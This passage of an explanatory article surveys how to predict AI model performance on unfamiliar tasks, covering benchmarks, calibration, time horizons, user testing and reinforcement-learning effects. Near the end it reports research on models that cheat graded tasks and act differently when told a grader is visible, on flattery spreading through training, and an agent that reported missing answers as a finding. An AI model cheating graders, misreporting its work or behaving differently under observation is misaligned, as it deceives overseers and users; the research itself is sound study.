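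Demands predict performance less well in some other settings. *Beyond the high score* (2025) tested a similar approach on AI agents that act in groups, using three kinds of assessor. The predictions were poor for several agents, and for two low-scoring ones they were no better than always predicting the average score. The paper suggests that the demands left out something that mattered or weren't informative enough. It drew ability profiles only for the agents whose scores it could predict to some degree, so those profiles don't show how well the method works in general.

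### Predicting from other models' results

If other models have already attempted a task, their results may help. Researchers on image recognition noticed that when they tested many models on a familiar test set and on a shifted one, such as new photographs of the same objects, the two scores often fell close to a straight line once they had rescaled them. This pattern is called accuracy-on-the-line. If the line were, for example,

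new score = 0.9 × old score − 5 points,

one would expect a model with 80% on the old test to get 67% on the new one.

Drawing the accuracy line requires the right answers to the new test. Researchers can avoid this by measuring agreement, which is how often two models give the same answer, whether or not it is right. For neural networks, the agreement line often has about the same slope and position as the accuracy line, so one can use it to estimate the accuracy line. This pattern is called agreement-on-the-line.

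Both methods assume that the same relationship between the two test scores holds for every model. The two made-up models from earlier both scored 80% on a public test of bug fixing, but one scored 70% on new bugs and the other scored 30%. A line would predict the same score on new bugs for both models, so it can't be right for both. RL on undisclosed tasks makes such differences between language models more likely, since each developer chooses its own tasks.

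Agreement between models is also misleading when they share a mistake. In Wunderlich's test, 33 of the 53 models got the car-wash question wrong all ten times, so any two of those 33 would have agreed almost perfectly.

Researchers have similarly tried to explain language models' scores on many benchmarks by a few underlying abilities. Zhou and colleagues point out that the abilities found depend on which models are included. One analysis found three, and another, a few months later and with other models, found only one. A method called observational scaling laws can predict a new model's score from such abilities, but only on benchmarks that were already part of the analysis, so it doesn't help with an unfamiliar task.

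#### Separating the model from the harness

For coding agents, *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. The paper splits an agent's ability into one part for the language model and one for the harness. In its simplest form,

P(success) = σ(model ability + harness ability − task difficulty).

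Suppose researchers have tested model A in harnesses 1 and 2, but model B only in harness 1. If the abilities of the model and the harness add up, the researchers can predict how B will do in harness 2. Predictions for such untested combinations were almost as good as the best possible predictions with complete results.

This is a little surprising, because OpenAI argued in response to the ARC-AGI-3 results that its models do best in a harness like the one it trained them with. If that effect were large in coding, we couldn't simply add the two parts together. Perhaps coding harnesses are more alike than the two ARC Prize used, or perhaps most developers train their models in several harnesses.

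The method does much worse on out-of-distribution predictions. The paper calls its difficulty estimates there a "coarse first estimate", which a benchmark's designer should refine with results from real runs. Predictions for a new agent on a known benchmark are more useful. Before the agent had attempted any tasks, the estimate of its ability was about as accurate as one based on its results on ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the initial estimate no longer gave an advantage.

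### What the model itself can reveal

A user could ask a model how confident it is. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate, before answering a question, their chance of getting it right. But Zhou and colleagues cite a later study of more than 100 tasks in which separate assessors predicted the results better than the models' own confidence did.

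RL can make calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated but became much less so after further training. One likely reason is that a grader that checks only the final answer gives a correct answer the same reward whether or not the model expresses doubt, so training doesn't reward the model for expressing it.

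A developer could design the grader differently. Suppose the model also has to state a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the grader subtracts (c − y)² from the reward, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²,

which is smallest when c = p. With p = 0.6, stating 60% costs 0.24 on average and stating 100% costs 0.40. RL can therefore improve calibration as well as damage it, but outsiders usually can't find out which kind of grader a developer used.

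A model that is well calibrated on tasks it was trained on may be badly calibrated on others. In an extreme case, Bhatia's puzzle solver gave very high probabilities to its wrong moves on almost solved boards.

#### Asking the same question several times

Another signal is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If only one answer is correct and the model gives five different answers twice each, at least eight of its ten attempts are wrong. This test requires only access to the model and some money.

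Asking a model the same question repeatedly detects only mistakes that vary. The 33 models that always failed the car-wash question would have looked completely reliable. RL may make this worse, because it tends to concentrate a model's attempts on fewer solutions. If a base model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, a user who asks ten times will probably notice that the answers disagree. If later training makes the model give the wrong answer every time, repeating the question will no longer reveal the problem.

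A refinement called semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing before measuring how spread out they are. Zhou and colleagues list it among methods that need a model's output probabilities or internal values, which users of commercial models often can't get.

#### Perplexity

Perplexity is the closest of these signals to a direct measure of familiarity. For a text of n tokens, it is

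exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(token) ),

where p(token) is the probability that the model gave each token after seeing the ones before it. If the model gave every token a probability of one eighth, the perplexity would be 8. Text like the text it learned to predict in pretraining usually has a low perplexity.

However, perplexity mostly measures whether the wording is familiar. The car-wash question uses ordinary words in an ordinary order, so its perplexity is probably low, but the answer depends on the part that is unusual. Perplexity, like membership-inference tests, is an even weaker guide to RL data.

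The perplexity of the *answer* may predict performance better. In the cipher experiments by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 did much better when the correct answer was a likely sentence. But the researchers knew the correct answers in advance. A user sees only the model's own output, and its perplexity could be misleading, because the model's typical mistake in that experiment was to produce a sentence that was too likely.

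### How long a task takes a person

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, predicts a model's success on a task from how long the task takes a human professional. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. The original tasks were about software and research and took people between one second and 16 hours. METR re-estimated the horizon with new tasks and software in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and it still doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019.

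The time horizon resembles the success curve in ADeLe, with time in place of the demand ratings. If h is the horizon and t is the time a person needs, a simple version is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how quickly success falls off. To use it on an unfamiliar task, one needs to know both t and the horizon for that kind of work. Suppose a task takes a person 10 minutes, and take β = 1. If the horizon is 100 minutes, the model should succeed 91% of the time. If it is 1 minute, it should succeed only 9% of the time.

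Differences this large do occur. METR's continually updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports similar exponential growth in other domains but at different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over "several orders of magnitude". An early version of the 2025 comparison put the horizon for operating a computer through its screen at about a hundredth of the horizon in most other domains.

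Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* reports that the best AI systems of the same period got a little over 40% of tasks right on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People got about 73% right and needed about two minutes per task. These scores are now old, but they show that a model with a horizon of an hour or more in software could fail at two-minute tasks that also involved a computer. Yet models could already find information in long texts that would take most people days to read.

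The comparison across domains is therefore more useful for forecasting progress within a domain than for predicting success on a new kind of task. If horizons grow at similar rates, a company that has measured a model's horizon in its own field can estimate when later models will handle longer tasks, but it can't use the software horizon in place of that measurement. METR also warns that, because its tasks come with little context, the horizon is closer to what a new employee or outside contractor could do in that time than to what an experienced colleague could.

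### Can one measure how jagged a model is?

If a model's abilities were fairly even, its results on a few tasks would be a good guide to the rest. Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose an index of how uneven they are. For each task i, they compare the model's score x with the average μ and standard deviation σ of a group of people:

z = (x − μ) / σ.

They limit z to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these values over N tasks:

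J = √( (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ),

where z̄ is their average. An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task.

They illustrate it with two tasks, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles:

| Model | z in mathematics | z on puzzles | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between their values, for example (1.99 + 1.02) / 2 ≈ 1.50. By this measure, Gemini became less jagged, mostly because it got much better at the puzzles. Morris and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration and leave measuring real models to future research.

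The index summarizes performance on the tasks that went into it, but it can't predict performance on an unmeasured task because it doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. A model that was strong on the puzzles and weak in mathematics could have the same J as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the complete list of z values would help predict performance on a third task only if one knew which of the two it resembled, which is again a question of distance.

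J can fall without a model becoming more even in general. If a developer trains the model on its weakest task, J falls even if nothing else improves. This may have happened with ARC-AGI-1, since there are signs that its puzzles had affected the training of another Gemini 3 model. J also depends on which people the model is compared with. The comparison group is made up of experts in mathematics but not in the puzzles, so comparing Gemini with ordinary adults on both would probably make it look more jagged.

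The index also works poorly for tests that models have nearly mastered. A perfect score gives a z of 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, so any model with perfect scores on both would have a J of 0.47, however uneven its performance on other tasks.

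## What can a user learn by testing a model on their own tasks?

A user can also find out how well a model does a task by trying the model on it. Experiments with professionals suggest that everyday use is a poor test, even for people working in their own field, although many people who use a model every day may feel that they have already tested it.

### Do professionals notice when AI misleads them?

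The Harvard experiment that popularised the word "jagged" has since appeared in a journal as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026). It involved 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Each did one task without AI, then a similar one under one of three randomly assigned conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts.

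About half of them developed a new shoe for a niche market in 18 steps, from brainstorming to a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of the steps, worked about 25% faster and got clearly higher grades than those without it.

The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential. A spreadsheet seemed to contain all the necessary data, but interview notes held details that changed the answer. On this task, GPT-4 made the consultants faster and less accurate:

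| Condition | Correct recommendation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and introduction to prompting | 60% | 26 minutes |

Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the recommendations written with GPT-4 as more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones, so a manager would have had little reason to suspect an error.

The experiment used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023 and included only one task of this kind, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed at it. Co-author Ethan Mollick writes in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs* that such a task was hard to find, and that the researchers used the model's blind spots to get a wrong but convincing answer. The result shows that skilled people can follow a wrong answer in their own field, but not how often they come across one.

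People can also misjudge AI on work they know well. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a 2025 trial by METR, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had made them about 20% slower.

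That figure is out of date. METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably biased the results against AI. METR thinks AI now speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. The gap in the original trial between how long developers believed their work took and how long it actually took is still a good reason to keep records.

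In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people used an AI tool less after seeing it make more errors. Whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference to their use, although a failure on an easy task is a warning that the tool's abilities are uneven. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people help from an AI model on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. One kind of help raised their accuracy by 17 points when the model was right and by 5 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong.

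### How often do models complete whole paid projects?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

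The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, has the latest scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out later.

Some of the rise may come from the harness. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until that agent approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with at most $30 for the models tested at launch.

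On these projects, the models' success rate didn't fall as the time a person needed went up, although METR's time horizon assumes that shorter projects are easier. The Center for AI Safety says that models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but can finish in a few minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours.

The average therefore doesn't tell a client much about a particular project. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that early successes were concentrated in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The odds of success are therefore better than average for a logo and probably worse for a floor plan. The projects are also better defined than most jobs, since they come with complete instructions and exclude discussion with the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham,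 2026) concludes that even high scores on such benchmarks wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

An organisation can learn more by testing models on its own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes picking tasks that people do regularly, trying them with AI and repeating the test over time. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, did this with five kinds of task at the organisation, graded by the standards it applies to its staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that work at this level still has to be rejected or revised. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying.

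### What do 60 successes in a row show?

Suppose a user draws n requests at random from those they expect to send, and the model gets every one right. If the model fails on a share f of all such requests, the chance of seeing no failure in the test is

(1 − f)^n.

With 95% confidence, the user can rule out any f that would make this less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate they can't rule out is the one at which (1 − f)^n = 0.05, so

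f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Successes without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A company that sends 1,000 requests a day could see 60 successes in a row and still face almost 50 failures a day. Had one of the 60 trials failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 7.7%.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, tests each model with 63 runs on 21 programming tasks, or three runs per task. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once, so three of its five failures came from the one task it never solved. Running a model once on each of 63 different tasks would better predict how it does on a new task than 63 runs on 21 tasks.

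Claude Fable 5 passed 57 runs. A difference of one run is far too small to show which model is better.

### How a rare kind of request stays hidden

Suppose 5% of a user's requests are of an unfamiliar kind, and the model fails on half of those but gets everything else right. The overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%. The chance that 60 random trials show no failure is 0.975^60, or about 22%.

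The limit is still correct in this case, because the overall failure rate is below 4.9%. But it applies to the average request, and someone who sends only the unfamiliar kind will see the model fail half the time. On average, only three of the 60 trials are unfamiliar requests.

The remedy is to sort requests into kinds and test each kind separately. Five trials of the unfamiliar kind would reveal the problem 97% of the time, and ten would reveal it 99.9% of the time. To estimate the overall failure rate, the user then has to weight each kind by its share of the real requests:

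overall failure rate = Σ q(x) × f(x),

where f(x) is the failure rate on kind x and q(x) is its share, as before. For example, if the model fails 1 of 40 familiar requests and 5 of 10 unfamiliar ones, the estimate is 0.95 × 2.5% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 4.9%. Simply counting 6 failures in 50 trials would give 12%, because the test included far more unfamiliar requests than the user normally sends.

Testing doesn't distinguish kinds of task that nobody thought to separate. A user who grouped trips to the car wash and trips to the coffee shop as "short journeys" could miss the difference between them. Old records help, especially complaints and requests that staff had to redo by hand, but they don't cover requests that nobody has sent yet.

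### Varying the distance on purpose

A user can look for such kinds by starting with a task the model does well and changing its subject, structure, length, format, or tools one at a time.

As a made-up example, a company uses a model to find the notice period in contracts with software suppliers. The staff take 40 contracts for which they know the answer, and make four altered versions of each. One turns it into a lease for farmland. Another adds a later amendment that replaces the notice period. The third adds 150 pages of irrelevant annexes, and the last puts the contract in a document store that the model has to search with a tool. They might get these results:

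| Version | Correct answers out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Original | 39 |
| New subject (farmland leases) | 38 |
| New structure (amendment) | 22 |
| Greater length (annexes) | 37 |
| New format (document store) | 36 |

Because each altered contract has an original, the staff can compare them in pairs. Suppose the model got 18 contracts wrong only with the amendment and one wrong only without it. If the amendment made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 1 would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. Suppose the split for the document store was 4 to 1. A split at least that uneven would occur in 38% of tests even if the change made no difference, so the company would need more contracts to tell whether the tool is a problem.

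The next step is to find out why the amendments cause errors. If experienced staff also overlook them, the altered task may be harder. If the model gets the answer right when told to look for amendments, it can do the work but doesn't do it unprompted. The staff should then include some amendments that don't change the notice period. Otherwise, a prompt that makes the model treat every amendment as changing it would look like a complete success. They should also test changes in pairs, since a model that handles annexes and amendments separately may still miss an amendment on page 140.

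A sudden drop like this shows that the model is unreliable on amended contracts in this harness, but not that the developer left such contracts out of training. They may have been in the RL data but too hard for the model to learn from, or a grader may have rewarded any answer that quoted a real clause. Good results with the farmland leases don't show that the training data included leases either, because the skill could have carried over from other contracts. The company can still decide which contracts to give the model without knowing which explanation is right.

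### Checking, prompting and fine-tuning

Once a test has found a weak spot, the user can avoid using the model for that kind of request or check its work. Suppose a mistake costs L, the model fails with probability f, and a check catches a share s of the mistakes. Checking an output saves s × f × L on average, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If a missed notice period costs $2,000 and a check catches 80% of mistakes, checking an ordinary contract, where the model fails 2.5% of the time, is worth up to 0.8 × 0.025 × $2,000 = $40. Checking an amended contract, where the model fails 45% of the time, is worth up to $720. Few checks cost close to $720, so the company should have a person read every amended contract.

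Simple checks can miss important mistakes. For example, the model could quote the clause it relied on, and a program could confirm that the clause is in the contract. This would catch invented clauses but not the mistake found in the test, where the model relied on a real clause that an amendment had replaced.

*How can we tell good AI from bad?*, a financial journalist's column in The Straits Times, says the most difficult case is work that is easy to automate but hard to verify. One project in the Remote Labor Index required a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice.

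Using another AI model as the checker has similar problems. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the index and adjusted it until it matched human ratings of earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so such a judge can help a user choose between models, but the user needs to check it against human judgement again whenever the tested model changes.

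Supplying documents or examples in the prompt can help when the model lacks a fact or doesn't know what the user wants. It works less well for standards that are hard to put into words. Hong and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, and it still produced a cluttered chart where the organisation's designer made a simple one. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models also struggled to learn from their own attempts at a complex board game. Adding material also makes the prompt longer, which can itself cause failures, so the user should repeat the test with the full prompt. The test set should not include the examples used in the prompt.

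If the developer allows fine-tuning, the company could train the model on several hundred amended contracts with the correct answers. These contracts would be the only part of the model's training data that the company knew completely. In the DataAlchemy experiments, a handful of examples was enough to teach a small model a missing operation. But Huan and colleagues found that narrow training can also damage other skills, so the company would need to test the model on new amended contracts and repeat all the original tests.

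### Why the results expire

A test result applies only to the model and harness tested, and suppliers change both. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it gave its coding tool, Codex, a new way to handle long jobs. Codex had relied on compaction, which could lose details such as why a fix had failed. With the new feature, Astra can keep notes and search older parts of the conversation. The feature was optional at launch, but OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. Anyone who had tested Astra on long jobs with the original settings would then be using a different harness under the same model name.

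Updates don't improve every task, so users should run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare their results on each one. They can also check their impressions this way. Ruby on Rails (2026) added Claude Opus 4.8 to its test because some users had found it better than its successor, Opus 5. Opus 4.8 passed 79% of the runs and Opus 5 passed 92%, so the impression was wrong, at least on those tasks.

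Twenty trials of each kind of task are enough to notice a serious decline. If the failure rate on one kind has risen to 20%, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 trials is about 1%. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% would take far more trials.

Repeating the tasks that the model failed is also worthwhile. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), people who use AI only where they trust it can miss improvements elsewhere. Fable 5.1 now usually gets a simple charting task right on the first attempt, so Epoch AI has removed the task from its evaluation. It has also partly automated that work.

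*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that progress was mostly gradual and broad, with little evidence of sudden jumps confined to narrow groups of tasks. This suggests starting the next round of tests with the tasks that the model nearly managed last time. But performance on the one task that a particular company depends on could still change suddenly, for example if a developer adds that kind of task to the model's training.

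## Would seeing the reinforcement-learning data make performance predictable?

Suppose a developer let an outside evaluator see every RL task, with its tools and its grader. The evaluator could look up the training tasks most similar to a planned use of the model, such as finding notice periods in contracts. They could also remove test questions that resemble training tasks, so that a high score would be better evidence of skill at new kinds of work. And they could devote most of the test to kinds of requests that customers send but the developer left out of the training.

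Seeing the reinforcement-learning data would clear up some of the confusion that hidden data cause. In the made-up example of two bug-fixing models that both score 80%, anyone who saw the data could tell which developer had used thousands of near-copies of the test. Bhatia could tell where his puzzle solver would fail because he had generated its training data himself.

It's less clear how much more accurate the predictions would become. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, RL raised a model's accuracy by 7.25 points on the problems nearest to its training data and lowered it by 2.5 points on the farthest. If the model had solved half the problems in each group before training, someone who knew the distances would predict an accuracy of about 57% on the nearest group and 47.5% on the farthest. Those predictions are useful to a company with thousands of requests, but both are too close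 to 50% to help much with a single request. A longer RL run might produce larger differences.

### Tracing an answer back to the data

Data attribution means working out which training examples are responsible for a model's output. One approach is to search for matching text. OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, finds passages in the responses of Ai2's open models that also appear word for word in their training data. This can reveal a copied sentence, but a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the same thing from other documents.

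Another approach is to estimate how a document changed the model's behaviour, as Ruis and colleagues did. Retraining a large model without each document would take far too much computation, so researchers approximate the effect.

Both approaches are harder to apply to RL, because the model learns from its own attempts, which aren't in the dataset. Two runs on the same tasks will produce different attempts.

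A task can also be in the data without having any effect, because a group of attempts that all get the same reward gives GRPO no training signal. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Mirage or Method?* when they trained models on logic puzzles with a similar algorithm. Early in training, some batches had no puzzles on which attempts earned different rewards. An evaluator would therefore need the attempts and their scores as well as the list of tasks.

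### When RL makes a model fail the same questions

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model whose RL data are misleading about what it can do. ICLR 2026 lists the study under an earlier title, *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*. A "model organism" here is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault so they can study it.

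The researchers put one of two tags, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of multiple-choice science questions. The questions were the same under both tags. First, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly under tag A and refuses to answer under tag B, while Bob does the opposite. Each response begins with the character's name, so the researchers could see which one the model was imitating. After this stage, the model chose each name about half the time.

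They then applied RL to questions with tag A only, rewarding correct answers:

| Questions | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL on tag A |
|---|---|---|
| With tag A | 40% | 63% |
| With tag B | 40% | 0% |

Training on tag B instead reversed the result. The model had retained its knowledge of science, because it still answered the same questions under the tag it was trained on. Its 63% under that tag was close to the 65.1% that the original Gemma model scored before any of this training.

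#### How RL selects among behaviours

Under tag A, Bob always refuses and earns no reward, so RL makes the model imitate Bob less often. Soon it imitates Alice almost every time, including under tag B, where Alice refuses.

Barzdukas and colleagues describe this with a simple model. A policy is a way of responding to prompts, such as Alice's or Bob's. Let wᵢ be the share of responses that follow policy i, and rᵢ the average reward that policy earns on the training tasks. The average reward overall is R = Σ wᵢrᵢ. If each share is written as

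wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σ e^(ηⱼ),

then RL changes ηᵢ at a rate of wᵢ(rᵢ − R). Suppose Alice and Bob each have a share of 0.5 and earn 0.6 and 0 under tag A. R is then 0.3, so η rises at a rate of 0.15 for Alice and falls at the same rate for Bob. As training continues, Bob's share approaches zero.

The formula also depends on each policy's starting share, which the RL data don't include. If two policies earn the same high reward on the training tasks, the one that started with the larger share increases its lead. The two could behave very differently on other tasks, and nobody could tell from the RL data which would end up with the larger share. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* makes the more general point that what a model does after training depends both on what the training selects for and on how likely each pattern of behavior was beforehand. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation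 effects on RL dynamics* calls such dynamics "rich-get-richer".

#### How much does this experiment show?

As with the small model, accuracy under the untrained tag fell to zero with a Qwen model, a Llama model and a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced the tags with a real difference between tasks, reading comprehension versus science questions.

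In another version, the tags were years. Fine-tuning gave the model three policies, which refused questions dated after 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively. RL on questions from 2025 made the model answer those, and further RL on questions from 2026 made it answer those too. Accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout. A developer who added the latest tasks to the training data every year would have kept finding that the model failed on the next year's tasks.

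But the researchers created these failures on purpose. None of the three policies answered a question from 2027, so RL had no successful attempts to reinforce. Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that natural failures may look quite different.

The experiment is also a weaker argument against disclosure than it first appears. Someone who saw only the RL data would find 480 ordinary science questions and expect the model to do well under either tag. Someone who also saw the 1,500 examples used for supervised fine-tuning would notice that Alice refuses under tag B and could predict the failure exactly. Asking the finished model a few questions with tag B would also reveal the failure.

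### The same RL data, different models

The starting model also matters in less artificial experiments. In 2025, Shao and others reported that RL could improve Qwen models at mathematics even when the rewards were random or incorrect, but that training with such rewards didn't help Llama models. Another group suggested that the Qwen models had seen the test problems during pretraining, and that this contamination explained most of the effect.

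Wu and colleagues tested both ideas on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the models on mathematics problems for the mathematics tests and on logic puzzles for the others. BBH is a collection of reasoning tasks, and Operation is one part of another reasoning benchmark, KOR-Bench. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Test | Before RL | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Incorrect rewards |
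|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen | Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| Qwen | BBH | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 30.3 |
| Llama | MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Llama | Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama | BBH | 38.6 | 49.1 | 32.1 | 30.2 |

To check for contamination, they showed each model the first part of a test problem and counted how often it completed the rest exactly. Given 60% of the text, Qwen completed 21.2% of the MATH500 problems and Llama completed 3.8%, so Qwen had very probably been trained on some of them. Neither model completed any Operation problems, yet random rewards still improved both models' performance on them. The effect therefore doesn't seem to require contamination, although this check detects only memorised wording and would miss training on similar problems.

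*Mirage or Method?* argues that random rewards help when a model is already good at a task, as measured by pass@k before RL. Almost any training can then make the model use that ability more reliably. For example, rewarding Qwen only for putting its answers in the right format raised its MATH500 score to 55.3%, nearly as high as random rewards did. A model that is weak at a task needs correct rewards to improve much.

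Pass@k isn't a perfect guide, though. Wu and colleagues class Qwen as weak on SynLogic, a set of puzzles, but random rewards raised its score there from 1.5% to 10.2%. They class it as strong on the Counterfactual part of KOR-Bench, where incorrect rewards lowered its score from 17.2% to 12.8%.

When trained on the same mathematics problems with the same correct rewards, Qwen gained 30 points on MATH500 and Llama gained 6. Part of this difference may arise because the Qwen model was a base model, while the Llama model had already learned to follow instructions. Either way, someone with the complete RL data couldn't have predicted both gains without knowing about the earlier training. In the controlled study by Zhang and colleagues, the same RL also worked or failed depending on what the model had seen in pretraining.

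#### Which skill improves?

Even with the data, it can be hard to guess which part of a task will improve. Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, studied agents trained with RL to answer questions using a search engine. The agents' task has four parts: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and extracting the final answer. For each agent, the experiment assigned each part to the version from before or after RL, in all 16 possible combinations. In one combination, for example, the version from after RL wrote the queries and the earlier version did everything else.

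The credit for each part is its Shapley value, which is the change in accuracy when that part is switched from the old version to the trained one, averaged over every possible order of switching the four parts.

Writing queries never accounted for more than 15% of the total gain. An evaluator who saw that the training was all about search might well have expected a larger share. Larger models and those that already gave well-formatted answers got more of their gain from extracting the answer. Smaller base models relied on improvements in reasoning and deciding that worked together. The same kind of search training can therefore improve different skills in different models.

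### Predicting traits instead of abilities

Some researchers are trying to predict how RL changes a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheats or admits to being unsure. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), the safety organisation Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common during RL. They report verifying it on several training pipelines and models. The main aim is to find out what makes misaligned traits spread, so that developers can remove the cause. The framework isn't meant to predict whether a model can do an unfamiliar task.

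*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate study, shows how such a calculation can work. It uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. Let s be 1 for a response that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't. If a training step multiplies the probability of each response by some factor v, up to rescaling, the trait's share changes by

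Cov(v, s) / (average of v),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far v and s rise and fall together.

Suppose 20% of a model's responses contain flattery, and a training step multiplies their relative probability by v = 1.2, with v = 1 for the rest. The average of v is 1.04 and its covariance with flattery is 0.032, so the share of flattering responses rises by 0.032/1.04, or about 3 percentage points, to 23%. This can happen even if the grader doesn't score flattery, provided flattering responses tend to be better in some way it does reward. If no response contains flattery, the covariance is zero and flattery can't spread.

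In experiments on small models, the equation tracked changes in a trait very closely. But it requires measurements of the model's own responses, including how many have the trait and how training changes their probability, which a list of tasks doesn't contain. The equation also describes only the prompts used for the measurements, so it doesn't predict how the trait will change on other kinds of request.

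#### How far do traits spread?

Traits can spread well beyond the subjects a developer trains on. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* describes an experiment in which OpenAI added a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and humility. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks for safety and related behaviour. Training without any health or science data still raised its scores on health benchmarks, so searching the training data for similar health tasks would not have explained the gain.

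Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes another experiment, in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst RL environments it could find, many of which could be beaten by cheating. The resulting model cheated often on graded tasks, but with ordinary requests it was no worse than the normal model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. When researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible, however, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused.

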